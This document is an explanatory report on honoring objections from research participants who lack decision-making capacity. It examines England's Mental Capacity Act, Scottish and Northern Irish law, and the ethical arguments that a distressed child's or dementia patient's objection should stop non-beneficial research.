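# Honoring objection from research participants who lack decision-making capacity

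## Capacity, assent and objection in research

Medical research normally requires consent, which means that an adult hears what a study involves, understands it and agrees to take part. Some people, including young children, patients in delirium and many people with advanced dementia, cannot do this, and researchers enroll them with someone else's permission. Many of them can still resist, and laws differ and ethicists disagree about how researchers should respond when they do.

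Suppose a woman with dementia joins a study of the disease with her daughter's permission. The study needs one blood sample and will not benefit the woman's health. A nurse explains the procedure and ties the tourniquet, but when she picks up the needle, the woman pulls her arm away.

Under an *any-sign rule*, the approach of England's Mental Capacity Act, the nurse puts the needle down at any sign of objection, however much or little the mother understands. *Child's objection to non-beneficial research* (Waligora, Różyńska and Piasecki, 2015) names two other approaches. On the *distress-based model*, an objection is valid if the person finds the procedure distressing or unwelcome. The nurse may first check whether the trouble is the needle or only a tight tourniquet, and fix what she can, but she stops if the mother still pulls away. On the *capacity-based model*, an objection has authority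 only if the person can understand and assess the study. If the mother cannot, her daughter's agreement stands. The nurse might wait an hour and try again more gently to soothe the mother, but the model doesn't require her to treat the objection as a refusal.

Others allow a *direct-benefit exception*, under which a researcher may override an objection if the study might provide a benefit that the participant cannot get elsewhere. This blood draw offers no such benefit, so the nurse stops. If the sample were a safety check in a trial of a promising drug that was available nowhere else, she might continue.

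### Capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate a particular decision. In *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026) use a trial that assigns treatments at random to illustrate the difference between understanding and appreciation. A person who understands random assignment may compare it to flipping a coin, while a person who appreciates it sees that she herself could end up on the placebo. Reasoning means comparing the options or working out their consequences, and choice is the ability to communicate a decision consistently. The mother would have to understand that the blood is for a study and not for her doctor, appreciate that she gains nothing from it, weigh a moment's pain against some benefit to other people, and give the same answer if the nurse asked again ten minutes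 later.

These abilities are not all lost at once. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, participants with Alzheimer's scored less than half of what the test required on understanding benefits and risks and on comparing options, yet most could state which treatment they chose. The study concerned treatment decisions, but the pattern carries over to research, where a clear yes or no is poor evidence of capacity. Much of the dispute over objection is about whether a person needs capacity for their objection to be honored.

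Capacity is also specific to a decision. Largent and colleagues advise researchers always to specify what a person lacks the capacity to do, never just to say that "she lacks capacity." A woman may be able to decide about a single interview on life at her day center but not about a randomized trial of a new Alzheimer's drug, partly because assessors may set a higher standard when the risks are higher. She may be able to choose her daughter to decide for her even if she can't make the decision herself. According to evidence cited in *No research for the decisionally-impaired mentally ill*, people with schizophrenia and related psychoses commonly keep the capacity to decide about research while lacking it for treatment.

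A diagnosis of dementia or a low score on a cognitive test therefore doesn't show by itself that a person lacks capacity. The researcher has to assess the person's capacity to decide about the particular study. One common tool is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, an interview of about 15 minutes that covers all four abilities. But instruments test appreciation in different ways. Among those covered in the systematic review *Assessment of decisional capacity*, some test whether patients acknowledge their illness and the possible treatments, while others test whether they can anticipate the consequences of a decision. A person with borderline capacity could pass one kind of test and fail the other, which is a difficulty for any view that makes the authority of an objection depend on the result.

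Lawyers also use "capacity" to mean *legal* capacity, the authority to hold and exercise rights and duties (Dalpé, Thorogood and Knoppers, 2019, *A Tale of Two Capacities*). A person can have mental capacity without legal capacity. For example, children as young as 12 often have cognitive capacities for consent comparable to those of adults, according to *Why children's research assent matters* (Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues, 2026), while European laws set the age of consent between 14 and 18.

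### Consent, assent, acquiescence and objection

The terms are easiest to tell apart by what each act demands of the person. Johnson (2023), in *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, separates four terms in this way. Her subject is animals, but she takes the terms from research with humans. This report uses "objection" where she and many others write "dissent".

| | What the person does | What she must understand | What it settles |
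|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Agrees voluntarily after an explanation | The study, well enough to have capacity for this decision | Authorizes her participation |
| Assent | Agrees affirmatively, though she cannot give legally valid consent | Something about the study; sources disagree on how much | Does not authorize enrollment by itself |
| Acquiescence | Cooperates and does not object | Nothing about the study | Does not authorize enrollment by itself |
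| Objection | Shows, in words or behavior, that she is unwilling to undergo a procedure or stay in the study | On most accounts, nothing about the study | Disputed |

Assent is the least stable of these terms. *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings* notes that guidelines on research with children have used it to mean "acquiescence", "knowing agreement" and "active agreement". The last two make it unclear what researchers are asking for when a child is not competent to agree. In *Seeking Assent and Respecting Dissent in Dementia Research*, Black, Rabins and colleagues (2010) found no consensus on how to define assent for adults. Their own definition accepts "a nonverbal indication of willingness to cooperate with study procedures". A Swedish team applied this definition in *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia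 care dyads*. They asked for assent close to each video recording and left a person out when they were unsure what he or she was expressing.

The standard for assent can be much stricter. Model wording from NIH (2026), the US government's medical research agency, requires an assenting adult to understand the general purpose of the research, the nature of the procedures and the concept of voluntariness. If the mother had held out her arm, that gesture could be assent for Black and colleagues, but the NIH wording would also require her to understand that she was free to say no.

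Under any of the stricter definitions, absence of objection is not assent. The US rules on research with children, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, define assent as affirmative agreement and do not count a child's failure to object. No US regulation requires researchers to seek assent from adults who lack capacity, which Largent and colleagues describe as a concern among ethicists. People may stay silent for reasons other than agreement. A patient on a ventilator may be too sedated to object. Children whose parents have already agreed may feel intimidated, and *Personalized assent for pediatric biobanks* cites findings that they struggle to say no even when they know they may. Others do not know that there is anything to refuse. Parents in one study that Norberg Wieslander and colleagues cite indicated that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to join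 a randomized trial, and some children with cancer have been unaware that they were research participants. Children who do not know they are in a study can hardly object to it, even if they can object to a procedure such as a needle.

Objecting requires less understanding than assenting. A person needs some idea of what a study is to agree to it, but she can object simply because she minds what is happening to her. The mother can mind a needle without knowing whether it is part of a trial or a check-up. Largent and colleagues hold that a person who objects generally does not have to give a reason or prove that she understands. Telling whether a given movement is an objection or a symptom is a separate and serious difficulty.

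Assent and objection also differ in their effects. Under Canada's national policy on research ethics, as summarized in the University of Alberta's *Assent, Dissent and Third-Party Consent on Behalf of Others*, a person without capacity can keep herself out of a study by objecting, but her assent is not enough to enroll her. There is a fair reason for this in a case like the blood draw, since a mistaken yes exposes the mother to pain and risk she would otherwise have avoided, while a mistaken no leaves her where she would have been had nobody asked. That reason is weaker when the study offers her something she needs. It also doesn't persuade defenders of the capacity-based model, who hold that objecting answers the same question as assenting and requires the same understanding.

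### Why researchers enroll people who cannot consent

Excluding people who lack capacity from research would avoid the problem, but it would also disadvantage them. For example, researchers cannot test a way of reducing delirium in hospital patients without enrolling patients who have delirium, which impairs capacity. Largent and colleagues consider the justification for including people without capacity strongest in cases like this, where the research concerns a condition that affects the participants and researchers cannot do it with anyone less vulnerable. They also accept weaker justifications, though never the researcher's convenience. A trial testing an approved drug against apathy in Alzheimer's could be limited to people with mild disease, but the results might not hold for people with severe disease, who also suffer from apathy. If a vaccine trial offers a real prospect of protection,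 it may be fairer to admit people without capacity even though the science does not require it.

The daughter is the *surrogate*, the person who decides in the participant's place. She should get the same information as any prospective participant and try to make the decision her mother would have made. If she has no evidence of what that would be, she goes by her mother's best interests. Surrogates often guess wrong about what the other person would want, but the daughter's guess about a blood draw is probably a good one. *Toward Revising the Ethical Boundaries of Research With Noncompetent Subjects*, an editorial, discusses a survey of more than 500 older people in which 92% would permit their own enrollment in a study involving blood drawing. This makes the case harder, because the woman who pulls her arm away may well have said yes ten years earlier.

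A surrogate's consent does not automatically override a participant's objection. Dalpé and colleagues note that surrogates for adults generally have a duty to consult the person and respect dissent. Largent and colleagues argue that an objection that persists after a reasonable effort to relieve the distress should typically prevail over the surrogate's consent, with a narrow exception for benefits available only through the research.

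An ethics committee, which in the United States is an institutional review board, reviews the study from a distance, before anyone approaches the mother. The board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the study has additional safeguards for people with impaired capacity. It can also have the researchers decide in advance how they will respond to objections. NIH requires protocols that enroll adults with impaired capacity to state whether and how the team will respond to dissent, and to justify any circumstances in which the team would not respect it. Its sample wording commits the team to respecting dissent and also to reviewing the reasons for it "before determining next steps", which may not give the nurse with the needle enough guidance.

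Much depends on whether the research offers the participant a prospect of direct benefit to her own health. Research that does not is called *non-beneficial*. Różyńska (2022), in *The Principle of the Primacy of the Human Subject and Minimal Risk*, describes the worry, in the case of children, that such studies put people who cannot consent at risk only for the benefit of others, and so may treat them as mere instruments. The usual answer is to cap the risk. Dalpé and colleagues find that international norms generally limit research with people who lack capacity to minimal risk, which the US rules define as no greater than the risk of daily life or of routine examinations. For children, those rules permit a minor increase above that level in non-beneficial research if it is likely to yield vitally important knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition.

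A single trial can contain both kinds of research. The US rules for children assess each "intervention or procedure", so a drug that might help the participant and an extra blood sample that only the scientists need can fall into different categories. The same rules let research proceed without a child's assent when the procedure offers a prospect of benefit that is important to the child's health and available only in research. The benefit need not be certain, and in a placebo-controlled trial some of the children will get the placebo.

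### Emulations

A *whole brain emulation* is a hypothetical software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its causal organization. Researchers could edit an emulation directly, such as by removing a memory, damping a mood or altering how it weighs evidence, and then observe what it does. An edit could leave the emulation unable to understand the experiment but still able to ask for it to stop, or to behave as a distressed person would.

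That is close to the mother's position, except that the researcher would have caused the incapacity and might be able to reverse it. It is also an open question whether an emulation could suffer, while nobody doubts that the mother can. Few publications address objection by emulations, so most arguments about it extend reasoning that ethicists first developed for patients and children.

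## England's rule that any sign of objection ends participation

In England or Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* would govern the mother's blood draw. Sections 30 to 33 cover research on people aged 16 and over who lack the capacity to consent to it. If the research would normally need consent, it is lawful only if an ethics committee has approved the project and the researcher follows the Act's rules on consultation and objection. The any-sign rule is therefore a condition of doing the research lawfully, and the committee's approval would not be a defence for a nurse who drew the blood while the mother resisted.

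### What section 33 requires

Section 33 applies to anyone who takes part in an approved project without the capacity to consent. Researchers may not do anything to her, or in relation to her, if she "appears to object (whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise)" to it.

The test is whether she appears to object, so the nurse does not have to be certain that the movement was a refusal. Pulling her arm away is enough, and a clenched fist or a muttered "no" would be too. Because the rule also covers things done "in relation to" a person, she can object to something that never touches her, such as a stranger taking notes in the corner of the room.

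The rule has an exception for acts intended to protect the person from harm or to reduce or prevent pain or discomfort. If the mother pulls away when the needle is already in, the nurse may hold her arm still long enough to remove the needle safely and press on the wound, even if the mother objects to that too. Drawing the sample doesn't qualify, because its purpose is to supply the study.

The exception is harder to apply when the study is testing a treatment. A researcher testing a new way to prevent bed sores could claim that everything she does to a participant is intended to protect him from harm. On that reading, the exception would work much like a direct-benefit exception, and objections would count for little in any study of prevention. A narrower reading, which allows only steps that keep the person safe and comfortable during the research, fits the rest of the section better, because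 a later clause deals with valuable treatment separately and sets a higher threshold for it. But the wording doesn't rule out the broader reading.

Researchers also may not act against an advance decision that is in effect, or against any other statement that the person made and has not withdrawn, if they know about it. For example, if the researcher knows that the mother told her doctor at 70 that she never wanted to be a research subject, the nurse should not draw the blood even if the mother now holds out her arm. The *Mental Capacity Act* guidance from the Health Research Authority, the national regulator of health research, was last updated in May 2026. It tells researchers to take an earlier statement in favor of research into account but not to treat it as consent, so a woman who would have agreed to a blood draw ten years ago can still stop one today.

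The next clause requires researchers to assume that the person's interests outweigh those of science and society. The nurse may not justify taking the mother's sample on the grounds that it is the last one the study needs and her distress will be over in a minute. But the clause only weighs the mother's interests against other people's, so it offers little guidance when her own interests conflict, as when she resists something that would do her good.

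In ordinary care, the Act resolves that conflict with the best-interests test, which sometimes allows staff to treat a person despite her resistance if the treatment is best for her. But according to the UK government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice Including the Liberty Protection Safeguards*, a revised code that has remained a draft since 2022, taking part in research is not a best-interests decision, because it does not usually benefit the participant directly. Researchers should follow her wishes and feelings instead.

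Under the remaining clauses, the researcher must withdraw a participant without delay if she indicates "in any way" that she wishes to be withdrawn, or if the researcher has reasonable grounds to believe that the research no longer meets, in her case, the conditions on which the committee approved it. In either case, the researcher need not stop a treatment she has been receiving in the project if stopping it would put her health at significant risk.

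### Stopping an act and withdrawing a person

Section 33 imposes a duty not to do the thing a participant objects to and a separate duty to withdraw her from the project. The two duties have different triggers and exceptions, so not all resistance takes a person out of the study.

| | Stopping an act | Withdrawing the person |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | She appears to object to the act | She indicates in any way that she wishes to leave, or the research no longer meets the approval conditions in her case |
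| What has to stop | That act | Her participation in the whole project |
| What may go on | Acts intended to protect her from harm or to reduce or prevent pain or discomfort | Treatment she has been receiving, if stopping it would be a significant risk to her health |

Suppose the mother's study involves one blood sample and a weekly half-hour session in which a researcher looks through old photographs with her and records what she remembers. She pulls her arm away from the needle. The following week she greets the researcher, picks out an album and talks happily until the time is up. She has objected to the needle, but nothing she has done indicates that she wants to leave the study. The nurse must not take the blood, but the researcher may carry on with the photograph sessions, which she seems to enjoy and would lose if she were withdrawn.

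Now suppose that she pulls away from the needle and, when the researcher arrives with the album, says "not you people again" and walks out of the room. When the researcher tries again the next day, she shuts the door. She has objected to both activities and has shown that she wants nothing more to do with the people running them. The researchers must stop both activities and withdraw her from the study, even if she doesn't use the word "withdraw" or give a reason.

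Many cases fall between objecting to a procedure and asking to leave the project, partly because a person can hardly wish to leave a project that she doesn't know exists. She may express the wish "in any way", but on a strict reading it must still be a wish about the project. The duty to withdraw her would then protect fewer people than the duty to stop a procedure. The Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice* (2007), the official guide to the Act, avoids this result by listing becoming upset or distressed as one way a person can indicate that she wants to be withdrawn.

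That reading is generous to participants but can go too far. If every sign of distress counts as a request to leave, the mother's distress at the needle would mean she also lost the photographs. The draft Code keeps the example and adds that a researcher may sometimes pause before deciding on permanent withdrawal, because it can take time to work out whether the research or something else caused the distress.

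If a researcher does not yet know whether a participant wants to leave, a pause is consistent with the duty to withdraw her "without delay", as long as the researcher does nothing she objects to in the meantime. But once she has made it plain that she wants to leave, the duty has arisen, and a pause in the hope that she will change her mind would breach it.

Section 33 also doesn't specify how long an objection to a particular act lasts, and its wording doesn't forbid the nurse to try again next Tuesday if the mother doesn't appear to object then. But if she pulls away every Tuesday, the approval conditions matter. Non-beneficial research must pose only negligible risk to the participant, which under the 2007 Code means that she should suffer no harm or distress. A researcher who has seen the needle frighten the mother three times has reason to believe that this condition no longer holds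 for her. The researcher must then permanently stop the blood draws or withdraw her, even if she has never indicated that she wants to leave.

### Treatment that continues after withdrawal

Leaving a study can be dangerous if the study supplies a treatment. Suppose a man with a severe brain injury is in a trial of an implanted device that controls his seizures. Once a month, the researchers fit electrodes to his scalp and record his brain activity for two hours. One month he pushes the electrodes away and tells the researchers to leave him alone for good. His doctors believe that switching off the implant abruptly could cause dangerous seizures.

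Under section 33, the researchers must withdraw him from the trial, but they may leave the implant on. The monthly recordings stop because they are for the trial. His doctors can still take occasional readings as part of his care if they need them to keep the implant safe.

The clause that permits this covers only treatment he has been receiving, so the researchers could not use it to move him on to the trial's next phase. It lifts the duties to withdraw him but does not mention the duty to stop acts he objects to, so they could not rely on it to continue if he fought the treatment itself. They would then have to show that the treatment was intended to protect him from harm, or hand the decision to his doctors, who would apply the best-interests test as for any other patient.

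The Act does not postpone withdrawal, but official guidance blurs this. The Health Research Authority tells researchers to withdraw a participant without delay "unless there would be a significant risk to his/her health", which could lead a reader to conclude that the man with the implant has to stay in the trial. The Authority's criteria for reviewing studies, *Compliance with national legislation regarding Adults unable to consent to themselves*, are closer to the Act, since they make an exception only where withdrawal would mean stopping treatment. In discussing the matching provision for cases where a relative advises withdrawal, the 2007 Code lets the person continue with the research while the risk lasts, but tells researchers to stop any parts of the study unrelated to the risk. The difference matters for the man because researchers who merely postponed his withdrawal might go on collecting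 data from him.

### Which research the Act covers

The Act applies to "intrusive" research, meaning research that would be unlawful to carry out without consent on a person who had capacity. The Health Research Authority includes questionnaires, interviews and observation where the law requires consent for them, so both the needle procedure and the photograph sessions can count as intrusive. Research that uses only anonymous data falls outside the Act. So do clinical trials of medicines, which have their own regulations and a different rule on objection.

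An ethics committee recognized under the Act must approve this research before it begins. Under section 31, the committee must find that the research is connected with a condition that impairs the participant's mind or brain, or with the treatment of that condition. It must also find reasonable grounds for believing that research confined to people with capacity would be less effective.

The committee must then find that the research either has the potential to benefit the participant without imposing a disproportionate burden, or aims to provide knowledge about the causes, treatment or care of the same or a similar condition. If the research offers only knowledge, the risk must be negligible, and the researchers must not significantly interfere with the participant's freedom or privacy or do anything unduly invasive or restrictive. A blood sample taken only for the study can meet these conditions.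 Finally, the committee must be satisfied that the researchers have reasonable arrangements for consulting others and responding to objections.

These conditions exclude some research that might help people who lack capacity. A woman who lacks capacity because of dementia probably could not join a trial of a new dressing for her leg ulcer if the trial had nothing to do with dementia. Under the draft Code, researchers should not include people who lack capacity merely for equity or to make a sample representative. Largent and colleagues are less strict and accept fairness as a reason to admit people without capacity to a study that might benefit them.

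### How a consultee can keep a person out

Nobody consents on the mother's behalf under the Act. The researcher must take reasonable steps to find a *consultee*, someone who cares for her unpaid or takes an interest in her welfare and is willing to advise. That would probably be her daughter. If there is no such person, the researcher nominates someone unconnected with the project.

The researcher gives the daughter information about the study and asks whether her mother should take part, and what her mother's wishes and feelings about it would probably be if she had capacity. The daughter should leave aside her own opinion of research. The Health Research Authority forbids the words "consent" and "assent" in any paperwork that asks for a consultee's advice. The draft Code also requires advice to be kept distinct from consent, but in one of its examples a researcher asks consultees "for their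 consent", so the distinction is evidently hard to maintain.

If the daughter advises that her mother would have declined, the researcher must keep her mother out of the study, or withdraw her if she has already joined, even if she is cheerfully holding out her arm. If the daughter advises that her mother would have agreed, the researcher may enroll her mother, but remains responsible for the decision and must still stop when her mother resists. The daughter can't authorize the nurse to hold her mother still, even if she says her mother would have wanted to help.

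A refusal can therefore come from what the mother once said, what she does now, or what her daughter believes she would say, and agreement from one of these sources does not cancel a refusal from another. This differs sharply from systems in which a surrogate consents, where the hard question is whether the surrogate's consent can override the participant's objection.

When someone needs urgent treatment, for example after a stroke, researchers may have to take measurements within minutes for the study to work, leaving no time to find a consultee. The Act lets them go ahead if a doctor not involved in the research agrees or, if there is no time for that either, if they follow a procedure the committee approved in advance. They may rely on this exception only while the urgency lasts. It removes the need to consult but does not suspend section 33, so a patient who pushes the researcher away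 has still objected. Under the draft Code, researchers in emergencies should take account of the patient's views "however expressed".

### What the codes add, and which one applies

Researchers working under the Act are legally required to have regard to the code of practice. They may depart from it if they can give good reasons. Ignoring it carries no specific penalty, but a court can treat the failure as evidence.

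The 2007 Code is stricter than the Act on objection. It tells researchers not to do anything to which the person objects, and leaves out the Act's exception for acts that prevent harm or pain. Read literally, it would forbid the nurse to hold the mother's arm still while removing the needle, which cannot be the intention. The draft Code also leaves out the exception. The Health Research Authority's review criteria include it, and add that researchers must act on any sign, verbal or not, that a participant does not wish to take part. The Authority also expects researchers to tell participants about the study as far as they can understand it, which gives some of them a better idea of what they can refuse.

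The draft Code advises researchers to consider whether a person objects to the research or to the care being studied. A man who hates his care home's bathing routine may resist every bath and still be eager to tell a researcher about it. If the researcher took his resistance as an objection to the study, the man would lose his chance to complain.

In another of its examples, a researcher sits in on meetings between social workers and their clients. If he senses that his presence is making a client anxious, or that the client doesn't want him there, he leaves the room and removes the client's data from the study, even if the client hasn't refused anything. Removing the data goes further than the text of section 33, which has no rule on data that researchers have already collected.

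This draft may never take effect. The government published it for consultation in March 2022, but Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen report in *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* (2025) that it was never taken forward. They add that the 2007 Code has not been updated since its publication and is out of date in significant ways. In October 2025 the UK government announced a further consultation and said that the responses would inform a final Code, to be laid before Parliament. Ruck Keene and colleagues found the scope and timing of that Code unclear. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Liberty protection safeguards resources* also notes that a Conservative government wrote the 2022 draft and that the present Labour government may not keep its policies.

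No final Code appears to have reached Parliament by October 2026. Researchers should therefore follow the Act and have regard to the 2007 Code. They can also use the draft, which makes sensible suggestions but has no statutory force.

The government has been dealing with a different part of the law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court changed the test for whether care arrangements deprive a person of liberty. A person without capacity can now give valid consent to such arrangements through words or conduct that show contentment, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* (2026). Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* (2026) reports that ministers have promised more guidance on the judgment but announced no plans for legislation.

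A research participant's contentment does not count as consent to the research. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) says that this definition of consent does not apply to care and treatment, and that the requirements of the Mental Capacity Act have not changed. The mother's contentment with her photograph sessions does not authorize them, and researchers still need the committee's approval and a consultee's advice.

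### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's Mental Capacity Act, passed in 2016, is so close to the English one that a single ethics review can cover a study in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Researchers in Northern Ireland also consult someone about the person's likely wishes and do not ask anyone to consent on the person's behalf.

Scotland's Adults with Incapacity Act of 2000 requires consent from a legal representative. According to the Health Research Authority, this is the participant's welfare guardian or welfare attorney, or the nearest relative if there is neither. Research other than medicine trials has no exception for emergencies, so a stroke study that could enroll an unconscious patient in England would first need a representative's consent in Scotland.

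The countries also differ when a participant consents and later loses capacity. In England her consent generally lapses, and researchers who want to continue need a consultee's advice and the approval of a recognized committee. In Scotland researchers usually continue to respect the original consent, so a later objection could seem to contradict what she really wanted. But the Authority's criteria on apparent objection do not distinguish between the countries, so a Scottish researcher who follows them would also stop.

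### Weak points in the rule

Section 33 does not protect a person who cannot show resistance because she is sedated or because dementia has left her too apathetic to care what happens to her. She can end up in research that offers her no benefit and to which nobody has consented. A right to object will not satisfy people who believe that this treats her as a mere instrument.

A patient who cannot object has to rely on the other sections for protection. The risk to her must be negligible, the study must concern a condition like hers, and a consultee can keep her out. These safeguards matter, but a committee judges risk in advance and for participants in general. The 2007 Code acknowledges that what is unduly invasive varies from person to person. An objection can reveal that a procedure most people tolerate is frightening this person, and a patient who cannot object lacks that check.

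Under the section, the person's interests are also presumed to outweigh those of science. Non-beneficial research is done for the sake of science, so if her interests always came first, it is hard to see how anyone could justify putting a needle in her for it. The presumption probably applies only when her interests and those of science conflict. While the mother sits calmly and the risk is negligible, very little is at stake for her and there is hardly a conflict. Once she pulls away there is one, and her interests prevail. This reading makes sense of the section, but it requires treating the discomfort a calm participant feels from the needle as negligible.

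A practical worry is that the researcher, who wants the sample, also decides whether the participant appears to object, whether she has indicated a wish to leave, and whether ending a treatment would endanger her. Section 33 doesn't provide for an independent observer. The wording helps somewhat, because "appears to object" leaves less room for convenient interpretation than "objects" would. The Health Research Authority also describes it as good practice to keep the consultee informed throughout a study with several procedures, for example by having the consultee attend them. A daughter who attends as consultee will often recognize her mother's "no" before the nurse does, but the Act doesn't require her to be there.

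Finally, the rule can keep a participant from getting valuable treatment, because the protection for such treatment begins only once she is receiving it. Suppose that the man with the brain injury had resisted the fitting of his implant at the start, and that the implant was available only in the trial. Unless the harm exception is read as broadly as a prevention researcher might read it, the researchers could not have gone ahead, however much he stood to gain. Defenders of the Act can answer that his fear was certain, whereas experimental treatments often fail. That answer is persuasive for most early trials, but less so when there is good evidence that the treatment works.

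## The argument that distress alone is a valid objection

English law lets the mother stop a blood draw that she doesn't understand, and Waligora and colleagues give a reason why she should be able to. Their argument is about children in non-beneficial research. Extending it to adults with dementia is a further step, but most of it applies to them too.

To object on their distress-based model, a participant only has to be able to form a preference and communicate it, with or without words. The argument for this has four steps:

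1. Taking part in non-beneficial research is good, but nobody has a duty to do it.
2. A person who declines to do something good that she has no duty to do needs neither reasons nor information.
3. Researchers already accept uninformed refusals from competent adults, who may say no without listening to a word about the study.
4. A child who refuses without understanding the study is in the same position, so researchers should accept her refusal too.

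### Whether anyone has a duty to take part

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it goes beyond duty. Waligora and colleagues use the philosopher David Heyd's definition, which has four conditions. The act is neither obligatory nor forbidden, not doing it is neither wrong nor open to criticism, it is morally good, and the person does it voluntarily for someone else's sake. Giving blood for research as a healthy volunteer seems to meet all four conditions, and nobody thinks worse of the majority who never do it.

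Waligora and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims a duty to take part in research, and they allow for one only in rare emergencies. Kantin's *Giving Children a Say without Giving Them a Choice* (2019) cites a stronger view from Shapshay and Pimple, who argued in 2007 that taking part is an *imperfect* duty. Like a duty to give to charity, an imperfect duty requires people to contribute in some way but lets them choose when and how. The idea has some force, since anyone who has taken a modern medicine has benefited from other people's participation in trials.

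But the argument can hold even if people have an imperfect duty to take part in research. A woman with a duty to give to charity may still walk past any particular collecting tin without explaining why, and she could decline any particular study in the same way. Even a strict duty to take part would not by itself justify forcing her, because people have many duties that others may not force them to fulfill. If a man had a duty to give his brother a kidney, surgeons still could not take it by force. A small child or a woman with advanced dementia presumably has no duties to science at all.

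Heyd's last condition causes more trouble for the argument. A four-year-old whose parents have enrolled her in a study is not acting voluntarily for the sake of other patients. Her participation is therefore not supererogatory, and it is odd to describe her refusal as declining a supererogatory act. This does little to weaken the conclusion. If people who could freely make a small sacrifice may decline to, researchers have even less justification for imposing it on someone who cannot make it freely. But the argument is then about what adults may demand of the child, rather than what she is doing when she refuses.

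### The adult who refuses without listening

Waligora and colleagues give the example of a competent 31-year-old woman whom a researcher invites to donate a blood sample or a nasal swab. She says no before he has explained the study. He cannot make her read the information sheet or listen to his explanation, and he has to accept her refusal even though she knows almost nothing about what she is refusing. Waligora and colleagues see no reason to treat an equally uninformed child differently, because both are simply expressing a preference.

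The woman, though, chose to remain ignorant. She knows that the researcher is inviting her to do something, that she may decline, and that he will go away if she does. A four-year-old who turns her head away from the swab may know none of this. She may think swabs just happen to children at clinics, like getting weighed. Defenders of the capacity-based model can say that researchers respect the woman's refusal because she is able to decide about the study, including whether to hear about it, whereas the child has made no such decision.

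The analogy also gives a child's uninformed refusal the same standing as an adult's, which would let children veto their own vaccinations. The same woman may refuse a vaccination or an operation without listening to the doctor, but hardly anyone thinks a four-year-old may do so. *Children and bioethics* notes that pediatricians routinely treat young children who object, and are sometimes ethically obligated to. The swab differs from the vaccine because it does nothing for the child, who may need the vaccine.

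The argument is therefore stronger without the analogy. The child has no duty to give researchers a swab, her parents have no duty to see that she gets one, and she minds it. The only thing left to weigh against her objection is other people's interest in the results, which would not justify forcing the 31-year-old either. On this version, the child only has to want the procedure not to happen, even if she doesn't know that anyone has offered her a choice.

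According to *Helping Them Decide*, a review of ways to help minors understand assent, young children are less likely than adolescents to dissent because they may not know that they can. A child who doesn't know she can refuse may sit through something she hates, so her silence is weak evidence that she is willing. If she does object, her not knowing that she could refuse is a poor reason to discount the objection.

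Waligora and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that letting a child object teaches her to make her own choices and preserves her trust in researchers, doctors and parents. The first argument is disputable even for children. A child who understands the risks of a study but not its benefits, or the reverse, is unlikely to choose well, so research may be a bad place to practice. The first argument also doesn't apply to the mother, whose abilities are declining, but the argument about trust does. If the nurse holds her arm down on Tuesday, she may not let in the researcher with the photographs on Wednesday.

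### Research that might benefit the participant

Waligora and colleagues limit their argument to non-beneficial research, and it would be hard to extend to research that might benefit the participant. Suppose a four-year-old with a severe immune disorder could join a trial of a promising drug, but she fights the injection. She would be taking part largely for her own sake, so Heyd's last condition fails for a second reason. Her parents also have a duty to look after her health, which may be a reason to give her the drug. Her own interests now have to be weighed against her objection. The objection might still be decisive, but the argument from supererogation cannot establish that.

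This helps to explain a pattern that Birchley's *Anything Goes?* (2022) finds in the literature on assent. Writers on research with children often treat dissent as a veto, while writers on children's medical treatment do not. Some authors say that a child's dissent should be decisive but also accept that doctors may override it if refusing treatment risks harm. These positions are consistent if the veto depends on the child having nothing to gain.

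However, a study can be called "beneficial" even if it offers participants very little. The philosopher Eric Chwang points out that a study with a small chance of a small benefit and a large, certain harm would still offer a "prospect of direct benefit" under the US provision on children's assent. He proposes considering the expected value of taking part, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a drug has a one in twenty chance of sparing a child ten days of illness, and the trial's procedures are certain to give her two equally bad days. Her expected gain is half a day and her expected loss is two days, so the expected value of taking part is negative.

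Ethics boards should reject many studies like this on other grounds. But if one went ahead, the child would, on balance, give something up for other patients, as a blood donor does, and the argument from supererogation would apply to her. It would also apply to an extra blood sample in a trial that was otherwise good for her, if the sample served only the scientists. The argument therefore covers somewhat more than the phrase "non-beneficial research" suggests.

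### Assent for autonomy, objection against harm

In 2003, David Wendler and Seema Shah defended a similar rule on different grounds. They asked why researchers should need the agreement of some children and not others. They argued that researchers should seek a child's assent out of respect for her autonomy, but should honor her objection because they have a duty to avoid harming her, which ethicists call nonmaleficence.

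Assent matters because it lets a child make her own decision, so she has to understand the research well enough to make one. Wendler and Shah thought that in non-beneficial research she must also understand the concept of altruism, though she need not be altruistic herself, because she would be taking part for the sake of others. Kantin lists five published responses that criticized this requirement. Wendler and Shah concluded that researchers should seek assent only from children aged 14 or older. A child can object without understanding the research, because a procedure can hurt or frighten her even if she has no idea what it is for. They therefore proposed that researchers respect the dissent of all children in non-beneficial research.

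In *Assent in paediatric research* (2006), Wendler again put the age at 14, because data suggested that most children can understand research by about that age. He intended this as a stopgap until researchers could assess children individually. It is still a high threshold. In 1978, the US commission that first recommended assent for children suggested that they could give it from age seven. Under Wendler and Shah's proposal, a ten-year-old would no longer have a right to be asked for her agreement.

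In exchange, she and every younger child would gain the power to stop non-beneficial research by objecting, which American rules do not clearly give them. The rules require researchers to seek assent only from children capable of it, and a speaker quoted in Clinical Research News' *Assent Process For Pediatric Trials An ‘Experiment For All Of Us’* (2022) said there is no requirement to let children dissent. A toddler whom the board considers too young to assent has no separate right to refuse.

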